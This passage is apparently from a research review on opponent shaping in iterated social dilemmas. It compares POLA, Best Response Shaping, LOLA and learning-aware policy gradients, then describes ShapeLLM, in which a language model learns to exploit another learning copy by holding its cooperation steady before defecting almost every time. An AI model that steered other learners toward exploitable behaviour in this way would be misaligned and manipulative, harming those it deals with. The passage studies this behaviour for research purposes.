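Against a perfectly rational opponent, an agent does better if it opens with a defection and then plays Tit-for-Tat than if it plays ordinary Tit-for-Tat. In both cases, the opponent's best reply is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last. The agent then scores −7 with the opening defection and −8 without it. But two agents that both open with a defection would defect against each other in every round and score −12 each.

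They then compared their agent with POLA in 50-round games of Coins on a 3 × 3 board. The table gives average points, and a higher score against a greedy player means stronger retaliation.

| Agent | Against a greedy player | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Best Response Shaping | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| POLA | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| Always cooperative | −0.31 | 0.34 |

POLA retaliated more strongly but cooperated less with itself. A search-based opponent that approximated the best reply earned more by exploiting POLA than it would have by cooperating fully. Against the agent from *Best Response Shaping*, the same opponent did best by cooperating fully. An agent can therefore retaliate strongly against a greedy player and still be profitable to exploit. These results come from three training runs of one method and six of the other.

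### Mixed groups of learners

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) studies agents that play a series of games against an opponent that updates its strategy between them. The agent is trained on its total reward across the series, so it can learn how its play in one game changes the opponent's play in the next. Unlike LOLA, the method does not need access to the opponent's strategy or learning rule.

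In their first analysis, which calculated payoffs exactly for memory-one strategies, such an agent learned to extort an ordinary learner. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Agents also learned to cooperate when they trained against both ordinary learners and one another, but they stayed in mutual defection when the group had no ordinary learners. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents move away from constant defection by playing against ordinary learners, and from extortion to cooperation by playing against one another.

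In the mixed group, an agent that starts out always defecting already punishes everyone but must learn to reward cooperation. Its probability of cooperating after it has exploited a cooperator rises first. By contrast, a learner trained only against Tit-for-Tat learns to cooperate but has no reason to withhold cooperation from anyone.

When Meulemans and colleagues started agents off as Tit-for-Tat players in the mixed group, the agents moved away from it because a somewhat different strategy was faster at teaching ordinary learners to cooperate. The new strategies still cooperated fully with each other. An agent can therefore learn to reciprocate without settling on the exact rule of copying the opponent's last move.

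The same study explains why LOLA agents can learn to cooperate. LOLA simulates an ordinary learner that starts from the other agent's current strategy. When LOLA looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated learner still plays much like the real opponent, so the agent responds to both at once. With 20 steps, the simulated learner moved too far from the real opponent, and each LOLA agent tried to extort the other, so both earned little.

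### A language model that learned not to retaliate

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the idea to Gemma2-2b-it, the language model Tennant and colleagues had used. In their method, ShapeLLM, one copy of the model, called the shaper, plays five 20-round games in a row against another copy, which updates its weights after each game to earn more points. The shaper sees the previous round and a running count of past outcomes, and updates its own weights only after all five games.

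The default training code in the TRL library treats each answer as a separate episode, so Garcia Segura and colleagues wrote their own version to give credit across rounds. This supports the suggestion that Tennant and colleagues' learner, trained with that library, was myopic.

| Pair | First player's average per round | Second player's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
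| Shaper and ordinary learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Shaper rewarded for mutual cooperation, and ordinary learner | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the last pair, the shaper's payoff was highest for mutual cooperation, which is why its average is so large. The ordinary learner's payoffs did not change, and it learned to cooperate.

Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection even when they were credited for rewards across rounds, so correcting their myopia was not enough to produce cooperation when both were learning. The shaper did far better than it would have under mutual cooperation. It cooperated much less early in training, held its cooperation rate steady for a time to keep the other model cooperating, then lowered it until it was defecting almost every time. The results were similar when the other model began with a different tendency to cooperate. All these results come from one small model that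 could choose moves but not send messages.

The exploited model had learned not to retaliate. It kept cooperating with a player who almost never cooperated in return, and fell about 77 points behind in a 20-round game. A Tit-for-Tat player could not have fallen behind by more than the gap from one round of exploitation.
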